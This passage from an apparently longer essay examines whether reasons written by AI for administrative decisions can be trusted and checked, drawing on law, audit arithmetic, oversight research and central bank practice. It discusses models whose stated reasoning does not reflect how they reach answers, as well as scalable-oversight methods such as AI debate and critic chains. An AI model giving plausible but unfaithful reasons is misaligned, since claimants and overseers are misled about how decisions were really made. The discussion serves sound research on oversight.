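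The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the Nevada plan as his main example in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025). He asks whether the tool will help referees apply the law consistently, or supply plausible rationales for them to approve so that they look more productive. He quotes a description of the process in which a referee who agrees with a draft signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. Approving a draft is therefore less trouble than disagreeing with it. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in the Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will become known as the bottleneck. These are predictions about how referees will behave. The number of drafts that referees change, and whether they change the result or only the wording, would be better evidence.

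Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, but Pasquale distinguishes this from using software because a clerk understands the facts of a case through experience of the world, whereas a language model predicts the next word. More practically, a clerk will tell the judge if the argument doesn't work, while a model may write a respectable ruling for either side.

### Insincere reasons that still constrain

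The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that even a rationalization can have value. He studied debates in constitutional assemblies, where speakers had interests of their own but could hardly appeal to them in public, so they had to appeal to the common good instead. Elster thinks this changed what they could ask for, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

A councillor who owns land near a proposed tram stop argues for the stop because many old people live nearby. If another district with even more old people asks for a stop next year, she must support it or expose herself as a hypocrite. Elster also points out that an argument that matches the speaker's interest too neatly arouses suspicion. To be convincing, she may have to accept a stop nearer to the old people's flats and further from her land, so her stated reason can affect the decision even though it wasn't what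 motivated her at the start.

On Elster's view, a public reason can constrain power without being sincere. So a duty to give reasons has some value even where premise 3 fails, but only if somebody remembers what the councillor said and would hold it against her. AI makes hypocrisy easier, because an assistant could find a respectable argument that fits her interest exactly, and next year a respectable distinction between the two districts. Her opponents could use similar tools to search her speeches for contradictions, so the balance may depend on who has better tools and more patience.

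Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, makes a related argument about individuals. He responds to the objection that it is unfair to demand operative reasons of a machine when people are often wrong about their own. He argues that people who give a reason tend to adjust their later thinking and behaviour to fit it. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with no experience, so she starts to treat experience as a real criterion. Her reason may have been false when she gave it, but it helps to predict what she does afterwards.

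He finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. Participants who had received the wrong photograph later chose between the same faces again, and they kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled some of them about their answers. Many accepted the false answer and justified it. Their changed attitudes persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

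Nothing that common AI explanation tools report affects what the model does next. Peters argues that this is to be expected, because institutions use complex models for their accuracy, and forcing a model to follow a simple explanation would usually make it less accurate.

The evidence that people do better is thinner than Peters suggests. A stable preference between two faces is weak evidence that an official will apply her stated grounds to the next hundred claims. Peters also argues that because people are seldom accused of inconsistency, their reasons must be mostly reliable. That inference might hold among colleagues who see each other every day, but claimants rarely see each other's letters, so they couldn't make the accusation. Self-regulation also comes too late for the first applicant, who has already received the false reason.

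Peters limits his claim to one human compared with one AI system, and leaves out combinations of the two. An institution that combined them could begin to hold the system to its stated reasons. For example, a city could store every ground its planning system gave in its letters, and send any new decision that conflicted with those grounds to an official. This would make some decisions slower, and perhaps less accurate.

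### What courts do about invented reasons

American courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought some of its preferred shares while the reorganisation was under way. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert these into shares of the new company, saying that courts' existing rules on managers' duties forbade it. The Supreme Court found that no such rule applied. The commission's lawyers argued that its expertise in reorganisations justified the decision anyway, but the Court refused to consider this because the commission hadn't relied on it at the time.

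The Chenery rule stops lawyers from defending an agency's decision with a better argument than the one officials used. The agency must adopt the new argument itself if it wants to rely on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this when it looked at the Chenery case again, reached the same result on the basis of its own expertise, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule gave courts no way to tell whether the commission had really reconsidered the matter or had found a stronger justification for a settled conclusion.

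The Court went further in 2019, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Emails and testimony that emerged in the lawsuit showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had gone looking for a department to request it. The Court thought the question could have been a reasonable choice, but by five votes to four it held that the stated reason was contrived and sent the matter back. The government soon dropped the question.

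This case comes closest to a court enforcing premise 3, but the circumstances were unusual. The justices accepted that officials may have unstated motives as well as stated ones, and objected only because the voting-rights explanation had so little to do with what had happened. The challengers also had a paper trail. Normally, as Mashaw notes, courts don't question officials about their thinking unless there are signs of bad faith.

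AI-written reasons would pass the Chenery test almost automatically, because a system can produce them the moment it decides. The census case offers more help, but only if a court has evidence beyond the stated reasons. An AI system doesn't email colleagues in search of a justification. The nearest equivalents are the instructions officials gave it, the test results they saw and the earlier versions they rejected. If an agency told its system to produce legally secure refusals, a court would learn more from that instruction than from a thousand of the resulting letters. A duty to give reasons would therefore have to require agencies to keep such records.

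Australian courts have instead asked whether the decision-maker thought about the case. Pasquale discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider submissions about land that Aboriginal women held sacred. He relied on a summary, but the judges held that the law required him to consider the submissions himself and that he could not substitute someone else's assessment. Pasquale wants courts to revive such doctrines for decisions that officials make with AI, though he notes that American law emphasizes explanation more than consideration.

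A duty to consider would catch a minister who signs an AI summary unread. It might not catch the Nevada referee, who attended the hearing and could truthfully say she had listened to everyone. Pasquale accepts that it may be very difficult to establish afterwards whether someone considered an argument or left a machine to refute it. The law professor Adam Samaha has discussed "thoughtfulness audits" for this purpose but has reservations about them, partly because of their cost and partly because a rubber stamp is hard to define.

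### Testing a reason against the decision

An investigator can rerun a software system's decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. For example, the planning system refused a 14-metre building and cited the 12-metre height limit. A tester can resubmit the application with the height changed to 11.5 metres and everything else the same. If the system now approves it, height made a difference. If it still refuses, the height limit alone does not explain the first refusal.

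If lowering the building changes nothing, height may still have counted, because the system may have had two grounds, either of which was enough. The tester would have to change both. Some systems also give different answers to the same question on different days, so one reversal proves little. Young reduced this problem by using a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but a tester working on a live system would need to run each version many times.

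Even when a test confirms that the stated factor mattered, other factors may have mattered too. The system might approve the 11.5-metre building in this district and refuse it in another. To find out, someone has to suspect a factor that the letter doesn't mention and then change it, as Young did with the hints. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) builds this distinction into its definition of faithful reasoning, which has three conditions, and a letter can meet one but fail another. The written reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, it should capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and changing it should change the answer.

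People without access to the system can instead compare real decisions, such as those on tall buildings in different districts. This also works for decisions by human officials. It can establish a pattern, but not why a particular application failed, because two applications that look alike in the records may differ in a way nobody wrote down.

Comparison can also make a false reason look true. Peters gives the example of a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, in a population where age and ethnicity are correlated. The system relies on ethnicity, but an explanation tool reports that it relies on age. If the two factors lead to the same prediction for 900 prisoners out of 1,000, the false explanation will predict the system's output correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. An auditor can detect the error only in the other 100 cases, and needs to look for them deliberately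 because a random sample of 20 would contain about two.

The remaining approach is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a small program, known as a probe, to read information from the numbers a model computes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes research that used probes to show that some models settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it. No one could discover this from the text alone. But finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model used it. To show that it did, researchers have to alter the internal state and see whether the output changes. They also need access to the model's weights, which a commercial supplier may refuse. Even with access, they may find only a pattern of numbers that doesn't correspond to any ground a lawyer would recognise.

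An agency could therefore make premise 3 much more credible for its software than for its staff if it kept a working copy of every version it used and let outsiders experiment on those copies. A right to receive a letter does not require the agency to do either. The tests also cover only what the software did, and in Nevada the referee legally makes the decision.

The department could learn about the referee's reasons by picking one appeal in twenty at random and having her write down her decision and main ground after the hearing, before she sees the draft. These notes might also contain rationalizations, as the stocking experiment suggests, but they would at least be her own. If they usually matched the rulings she later signed, claimants would have some basis for trusting the reasons they receive. However, writing the notes would take some of the time that Nevada bought the tool to save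 in those cases.

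## Whether people can check the reasons AI supplies

Premise 4 is that people can check reasons as fast as an institution issues them. Even if Nevada's referees wrote honest notes, somebody would have to compare them with the signed rulings. If nobody checks, a system that has given true reasons for years could start giving false ones without anyone noticing. Checking can fail because there are too many reasons to read, because readers don't know enough to recognise a bad one, or because a bad one persuades them.

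### A million decisions a year

Suppose a tax authority uses software to issue a million decisions a year, each with a page of reasons, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each page against the case file. Checking them all would take about 167,000 hours. A full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 hours a year, so the authority would need roughly 100 people who did nothing else. A rich country could pay for that, but if the software made ten million decisions the following year, the authority would need 1,000 people.

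Reading a random sample takes far less time than reading every decision. Suppose 1 per cent of the decisions share a fault, such as counting a gift as income. The chance that a sample of *n* decisions contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299. One person could read 299 decisions in about 50 hours. The same sample size would be enough for ten million decisions, because it depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on the total number of decisions.

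A reviewer who finds one faulty decision among the 299 learns little about how many people the fault affects. The true rate could plausibly be anything from under 0.01 per cent to nearly 2 per cent, which means fewer than 100 people or more than 18,000. To have the same chance of catching a rarer fault, one that occurs in one decision out of 10,000, the authority would have to check about 30,000 decisions, which would take 5,000 hours of reading. Reviewers who know where to look can check far fewer. If all the decisions that miscounted gifts came from one region with 5 per cent of the taxpayers, a fifth of that region's decisions would be faulty, and checking 14 of them would be enough.

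These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she recognises only one case in five, she will notice it in 0.2 per cent of the decisions she reads, and the sample has to grow to about 1,500. If she recognises none, because counting the gift as income looks right to her, she could read all million decisions without finding the fault. Sampling therefore solves most of the volume problem for common faults, as long as the reviewers are competent and actually read the files.

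### Signing without reading

In early 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken the doctors 50,000 hours instead of about 100.

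Cigna still gave the patients a reason. It wrote to Nick van Terheyden, a physician, that his $350 blood test was not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his record and found the test justified. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal.

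Cigna (2023) replied that the process uses simple code-matching software and no AI, that it covers relatively cheap procedures after the patient has had them, and that it speeds up payments to doctors. If the software is that simple, rubber-stamping doesn't depend on advanced AI. The insurer needed a doctor's signature, and getting one cost less if the doctor didn't read the claim. Doctors also faced time pressure on more serious decisions. A follow-up article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before expensive treatment. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

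A better-documented example comes from software engineering. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews. The company almost reached the target after ten months. By then, the total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

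| Share of proposed code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and handled the extra load by approving twice as many changes without comment as before. Because there were more reviewers, the number of changes that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number that received none roughly quadrupled.

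Quality did not fall by the company's crude measures. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the faults may take longer to surface, since these measures rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI. The result offers little reassurance for a benefits office, because a crash often exposes bad code, whereas the office may never learn that it wrongly refused someone a benefit if that person gives up.

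Legislators often respond to automation by requiring a person in the process. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Green argues that the more demanding policies fail too, because most research finds that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

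One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less closely. It persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Reviewers who disagree with the system may not improve decisions either. American judges frequently override risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that this increases detention and widens racial disparities.

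Green adds that oversight rules reassure the public and shift blame from those who chose a system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Some reviewers do catch mistakes, such as the staff in Allegheny County who corrected many of their screening tool's errors. But an agency should have to show that its own reviewers do so before it counts them as a safeguard.

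### Explanations and wrong advice

Reviewers might catch more of an AI system's mistakes if the system explained its output. Researchers study this problem as "overreliance". *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or letting the system make a decision it should not make.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, people successfully overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations improved average accuracy without helping people tell good advice from bad. An office that looked only at overall accuracy would think its explanations were working,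 even though its staff still missed about six in ten wrong answers.

Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people accept right and wrong recommendations alike. Green cites an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment he discusses, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

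Some measures do help people catch wrong answers. *Is That Clear?* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, but links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. Prompting people to deliberate can also reduce overreliance, although they tend to like such systems less, which is a problem for any agency that judges its software by staff satisfaction. People also rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking it. Cigna's doctors had a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared, so they had little reason to think checking was worth their while.

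A duty to give reasons could reflect these findings by requiring references as well as prose. A reviewer can check "you earned 1,240 in March (payslip, page 3)" in half a minute by opening the payslip. She has no comparably quick way to check three fluent paragraphs about the claimant's overall financial position. But references don't reveal what the system left out. If it ignored a letter from the employer correcting the payslip, every reference would still be accurate.

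### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer has to know what a complete file looks like to notice that a letter is missing. People usually learn this by deciding cases themselves, and they may forget it once software decides for them.

The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that had measured the loss directly. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and a change in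 the mix of patients might explain some of the fall.

A newer study did not find this effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had the software and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while they used it, but afterwards their rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

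The Norwegian figures make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among the experienced doctors in those clinics. But the software hadn't improved these doctors' detection while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, though they studied only six people. This evidence leaves uncertain whether using AI reduces an individual's skill.

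Colonoscopy is also a mild test, because all these doctors kept examining patients themselves. An official who approves AI drafts may never decide a claim again, and her successor may never have decided one. Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, worry more about this kind of loss. They argue that an institution keeps its expertise by passing it from one employee to the next, who adapts it to new circumstances. Once AI looks good enough to replace human judgment, financial pressure leads the institution to replace people, and nobody is left to pass the knowledge on or receive it.

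Hartzog and Silbey think this happens whether or not the AI is accurate. Staff become less skilled and less valued if it is right, and must spend their time finding and repairing its mistakes if it is wrong. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

That goes well beyond their evidence. They describe the research on skill loss as early, and one study they rely on for it is a survey in which office workers reported their own mental effort. If accurate and inaccurate AI both count as harmful, it is also hard to say what result would prove them wrong. Their point about handing down knowledge is more convincing than their prediction because it doesn't require anyone's skill to fade. The imaginary city's transport officials may have stayed sharp until their last day, but they retired without successors. A city could prevent this by having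 its staff decide, say, one claim in twenty from the beginning without AI, and it could compare their decisions with the software's. But it would have to keep paying for this even in years when the software seemed never to be wrong.

### Reasons that persuade

A skilled reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a bad reason because the AI system argues for it well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI system or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

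The AI systems' toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants' opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI increased donations to the charity Save the Children, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

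The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, and the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims barely correlated with their impression that the other side had made things up (r = 0.05).

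The systems in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, so their success in persuading people is poor evidence that they are right. Suppose a benefits system makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time, and its reasons convince a reviewer in 90 per cent of those cases but also in 85 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. When the reasons convince her, the chance that the decision is right rises only from 90 to 90.5 per cent, although she probably feels much surer. Reading the reasons is useful only if they convince her much less often when the decision is wrong.

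The experiments tested opinions on public policy among paid volunteers, and a trained official with a case file may be harder to persuade. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. That should reassure a claimant less than it would a political campaigner's opponents, because a reviewer's decision takes effect the day she signs it.

The result with restricted AI suggests that limiting the length of a statement of reasons would be an easy precaution. A reviewer who takes two minutes to check a factual claim could check 12 claims in 24 minutes, but 37 would take her 74 minutes. But officials would have to send complicated cases to someone with more time, and a short statement makes it easier to leave out something inconvenient.

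### AI critics before a human judge

Another precaution is to have a second AI system argue the opposite, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 and called debate. Two equally capable systems defend different answers to a question, each points out the other's mistakes, and a person who couldn't have answered the question alone decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

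Early experiments on debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Later experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, AI judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than AI judges who answered the question without one.

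Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement about half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, no better than guessing.

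An official who reads one AI-written draft is in much the same position as the group with the single adviser, except that a working system would be right far more than half the time. Debate let people notice that one side's case was weak, but the improvement was modest. People who read a debate scored less than eight points above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and part of their gain reflects how badly they started. No agency would let reviewers overturn decisions if they were wrong in four cases out of ten.

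Pooling the votes of small groups of judges, and giving confident members more weight, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. An agency that wants a second opinion should therefore collect separate verdicts before its reviewers talk.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would make debate much cheaper, but tests gave inconsistent results. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven judges from different models improved when they deliberated.

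In a debate, two AI systems compete to persuade a judge, who can lose track of the argument when both are fluent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which the systems instead work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average. In a benefits case, the systems might narrow a dispute about someone's entire finances to whether a deposit on 4 May was a loan or a wage, which the reviewer could settle by looking at the loan agreement.

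Critics also help with volume because they can read everything. If a critic examined all the tax authority's million decisions and objected to one in a hundred, people would have to judge 10,000 disputes. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,700 hours, or one full-time job. A critic that objected to one decision in five would create work for 20 people, so critics need an incentive to object selectively. The authority would also have to check a sample of the decisions that drew no objection to find out what the critic misses.

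### Summaries, auditors and courts

If an AI summary cut the reading from ten minutes to one, ten reviewers could cover a million decisions, but they would be checking the summaries instead of the files. If the system that made a decision also wrote the summary, it would probably leave out the same evidence that it left out of its reasons, such as a letter from the employer. Summaries are safer for sorting cases than for approving them, and even for sorting, somebody should compare a random few hundred with the full files.

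Specialist auditors have the time and training that ordinary reviewers lack. If they work blind, as the housing agency's auditors would, they also avoid automation bias and persuasion. The independent reviewer who saw that van Terheyden's test was justified needed only the medical record and enough time to read it. An agency can measure how well its auditors find faults by slipping files with known faults into their work. If they find 12 out of 60, they recognise about one fault in five, so the agency needs a sample of 1,500 instead of 299.

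Courts examine decisions more deeply than auditors do, because both sides search for weaknesses and a judge can demand documents the agency wants to withhold. But courts hear few cases, and those cases are not a random sample. If 5 per cent of Cigna's 300,000 rejected claims had led to an appeal, 285,000 would have gone unexamined, and the people who appealed would have been unusually persistent or, like van Terheyden, medically trained. A court is most useful after someone else has found a pattern, because one ruling can then settle thousands of similar cases if the agency applies it. In the Robodebt affair, the tribunal ruled against income averaging hundreds of times before the government stopped using it.

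### Who checks the checking AI

One objection to any remedy that uses AI to check AI is that the checker also needs checking. People need a critic because they can't judge the first system's reasons unaided. If they can't judge the critic's reasons either, they need a third system to check the critic, and so on. The chain ends either with something a person can verify or with a system that people simply trust, and if they were willing to trust a system without checking it, they could have trusted the first one.

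Defenders of AI checking can reply that people don't need to understand or trust any single checker, provided that the checkers are independent and have reasons to expose each other. A juror doesn't trust either lawyer, and may not follow everything they know, but she can learn a lot from what each says about the other's case. Finding a mistake is also much harder than confirming one. If an AI checker searches 4,000 pages by methods nobody understands and reports that the missing bank statement is on page 212, a reviewer only has to turn to that page to confirm it.

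Using several checkers helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose three checkers each miss half of all faults. If they miss faults independently, only one fault in eight gets past all three. If they run on the same underlying model and share its blind spots, half the faults get past, and the second and third checkers add reassurance without catching anything more. A handful of companies make the most capable models and train them on much of the same text, so an agency could buy from three suppliers and still get checkers that miss many of the same faults.

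The reply also works better for some disputes than for others. Two systems can reduce an argument about a bank statement to a single page, but the imaginary city's forecast of evening bus passengers may depend on hundreds of small assumptions, none of them plainly wrong. Checking becomes harder as the supervised system improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues, who compared several methods of supervising a stronger AI system with a weaker one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

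An agency can test how reliable its checkers are without understanding how they work. It could plant 200 known faults among its real decisions, count how many each checker misses, and see whether different checkers miss the same ones. The results would cover only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, so the agency would still need people who know the work well enough to think of new ones.

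## Central banks and expert agencies as precedents

Long before AI, legislators supervised people who knew more than they did. Few members of parliament could tell whether an interest rate of 3.75 or 4 per cent suits the economy better, yet they let a central bank decide and require it to explain its decision. If explanations keep central bankers under control, a duty to give reasons might do the same for the imaginary city's budget system. But central bankers also work under several other constraints, and it may be those that keep them under control.

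### Delegating to people who know more

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) gives the example of a car owner and a mechanic. The owner wants a good, cheap repair, while the mechanic wants to make money and can charge for unnecessary work because the owner can't judge what the car needs. She could prevent this by watching every step, but then she might as well repair the car herself, so delegating means accepting some ignorance.

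Dowding and Taylor apply this account to algorithms. An algorithm may work against its user even though it isn't greedy, either because the company behind it put profit first or because it learned the wrong pattern from its data. Publishing the code of a large model doesn't solve the problem, since following all its calculations would mean redoing its work. They conclude that people need to be able to evaluate an agent more than they need to see inside it. An airline passenger can rely on the institutions that set and enforce safety standards without understanding the aircraft. For algorithms, they suggest auditors, certification and a choice between competing systems.

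They limit the argument to harms suffered by users who have some say in adopting the algorithm. A film viewer can switch to another streaming service, but someone in the outer districts can't choose her own budget system. She is more like a citizen under a central bank, which has no competitor and which she can influence only through the people she elects.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to officials whom it shields from day-to-day politics. In outline, he thinks legislators should do so only if:

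- they can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it;
- society has broadly settled that it wants the goal;
- politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves;
- the agency has tools that work, and experts outside it can judge how it uses them;
- the agency won't have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses;
- the legislature is able to oversee the agency.

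Low inflation meets these conditions fairly well. Most people want it, but a government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates and leave the inflation to its successor. Tucker also wants the agency to publish the principles it follows, explain its decisions, and know in advance what happens in an emergency. Explanations are one part of the agency's design, which legislators should consider only after applying the other tests.

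The city's budget system fails those tests, however well it could explain its choices. Whether to run buses at a loss for the outer districts is a choice about who gains and who loses, and the residents haven't settled it. On Tucker's principles, the council should make that choice.

### The governor's letter

British law makes price stability the Bank of England's main objective, and the government sets the inflation target at 2 per cent. A nine-member committee votes on the interest rate. The Bank publishes the minutes and each member's vote, and committee members answer questions from MPs. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can give the Bank orders for a short period, subject to Parliament's approval. The United States has a similar arrangement, although the Federal Reserve chose its 2 per cent target itself. Congress has told the Fed to pursue stable prices and maximum employment,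 and the Fed's chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

Britain also requires its central bank to explain missed inflation targets. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, and another after three months if inflation is still that far from the target. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, the letter should explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target, how the committee has traded off inflation against output, and how this serves the government's objectives.

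In April 2026 the governor, Andrew Bailey, had to write because inflation had reached 3.3 per cent. Bailey (2026) mainly blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre in February to about 157 pence in April, and energy prices directly contributed 0.3 percentage points to inflation in March. Services inflation of 4.5 per cent also contributed. The committee had kept the interest rate at 3.75 per cent. Bailey gave a forecast for each of the next two quarters and sent a copy to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the Bank.

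The letter is much less specific about the committee's own choices than about petrol. Bailey wrote only that inflation would return to target "sustainably in the medium term". He listed considerations that affect the timing, but didn't state how much growth or employment the committee was willing to give up to return inflation to target sooner. That trade-off is the part of the decision that politicians and voters are best placed to dispute.

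The chancellor replied the same day. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), she acknowledged the forecast and repeated that the committee sets policy to meet the target. In HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025), her reply to a letter from the previous December, she welcomed the Bank's judgement that price pressures were easing. She did not cross-examine the Bank in either reply. The open letter is probably more useful because it gives MPs, journalists and economists a dated forecast that they can later compare with what happened.

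A letter also can't prevent a large miss. HM Treasury (2022) published an exchange that followed inflation of 10.1 per cent, five times the target, even though the Bank had been explaining itself throughout. But because the Bank had also published its forecasts, outsiders could show how wrong they had been, and the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review them. In 2024 he recommended that it rely less on a central forecast and more on alternative scenarios. Bailey's 2026 letter describes three scenarios for energy prices. Published reasons did contribute to a change in this case, though it took an embarrassing failure and an outsider with Bernanke's standing.

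### What publicity did to the Federal Reserve

A duty to give reasons may change how people decide as well as what they publish. The best evidence comes from an unplanned change at the Federal Reserve. Staff had recorded meetings of its interest-rate committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most of them learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect their future remarks to be published the same way.

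The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would be harmful. He thought members would stop testing half-formed ideas on each other, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Economic theory suggests that publicity can also help, because people who know that others will judge their work may prepare better, an effect economists call discipline. But people who are unsure of their ability may also avoid standing out, an effect called conformity.

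Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested for conformity using a record of which members had disagreed with Greenspan during the discussion. They found that members became less willing to disagree with him after 1993.

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for both effects in meetings from 1989 to 1997, concentrating on the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, which they could prepare for, and then had a more spontaneous discussion of what to do, which Greenspan opened with his own proposal. The researchers counted words, numbers, questions and separate statements, and used software that groups words into topics to measure what each member talked about.

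In the second discussion, the average member used about 30 per cent more words after the change and 45 per cent more numbers, but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. This sounds like people reading from prepared notes. However, economic conditions also changed around the same time, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed some short interruptions.

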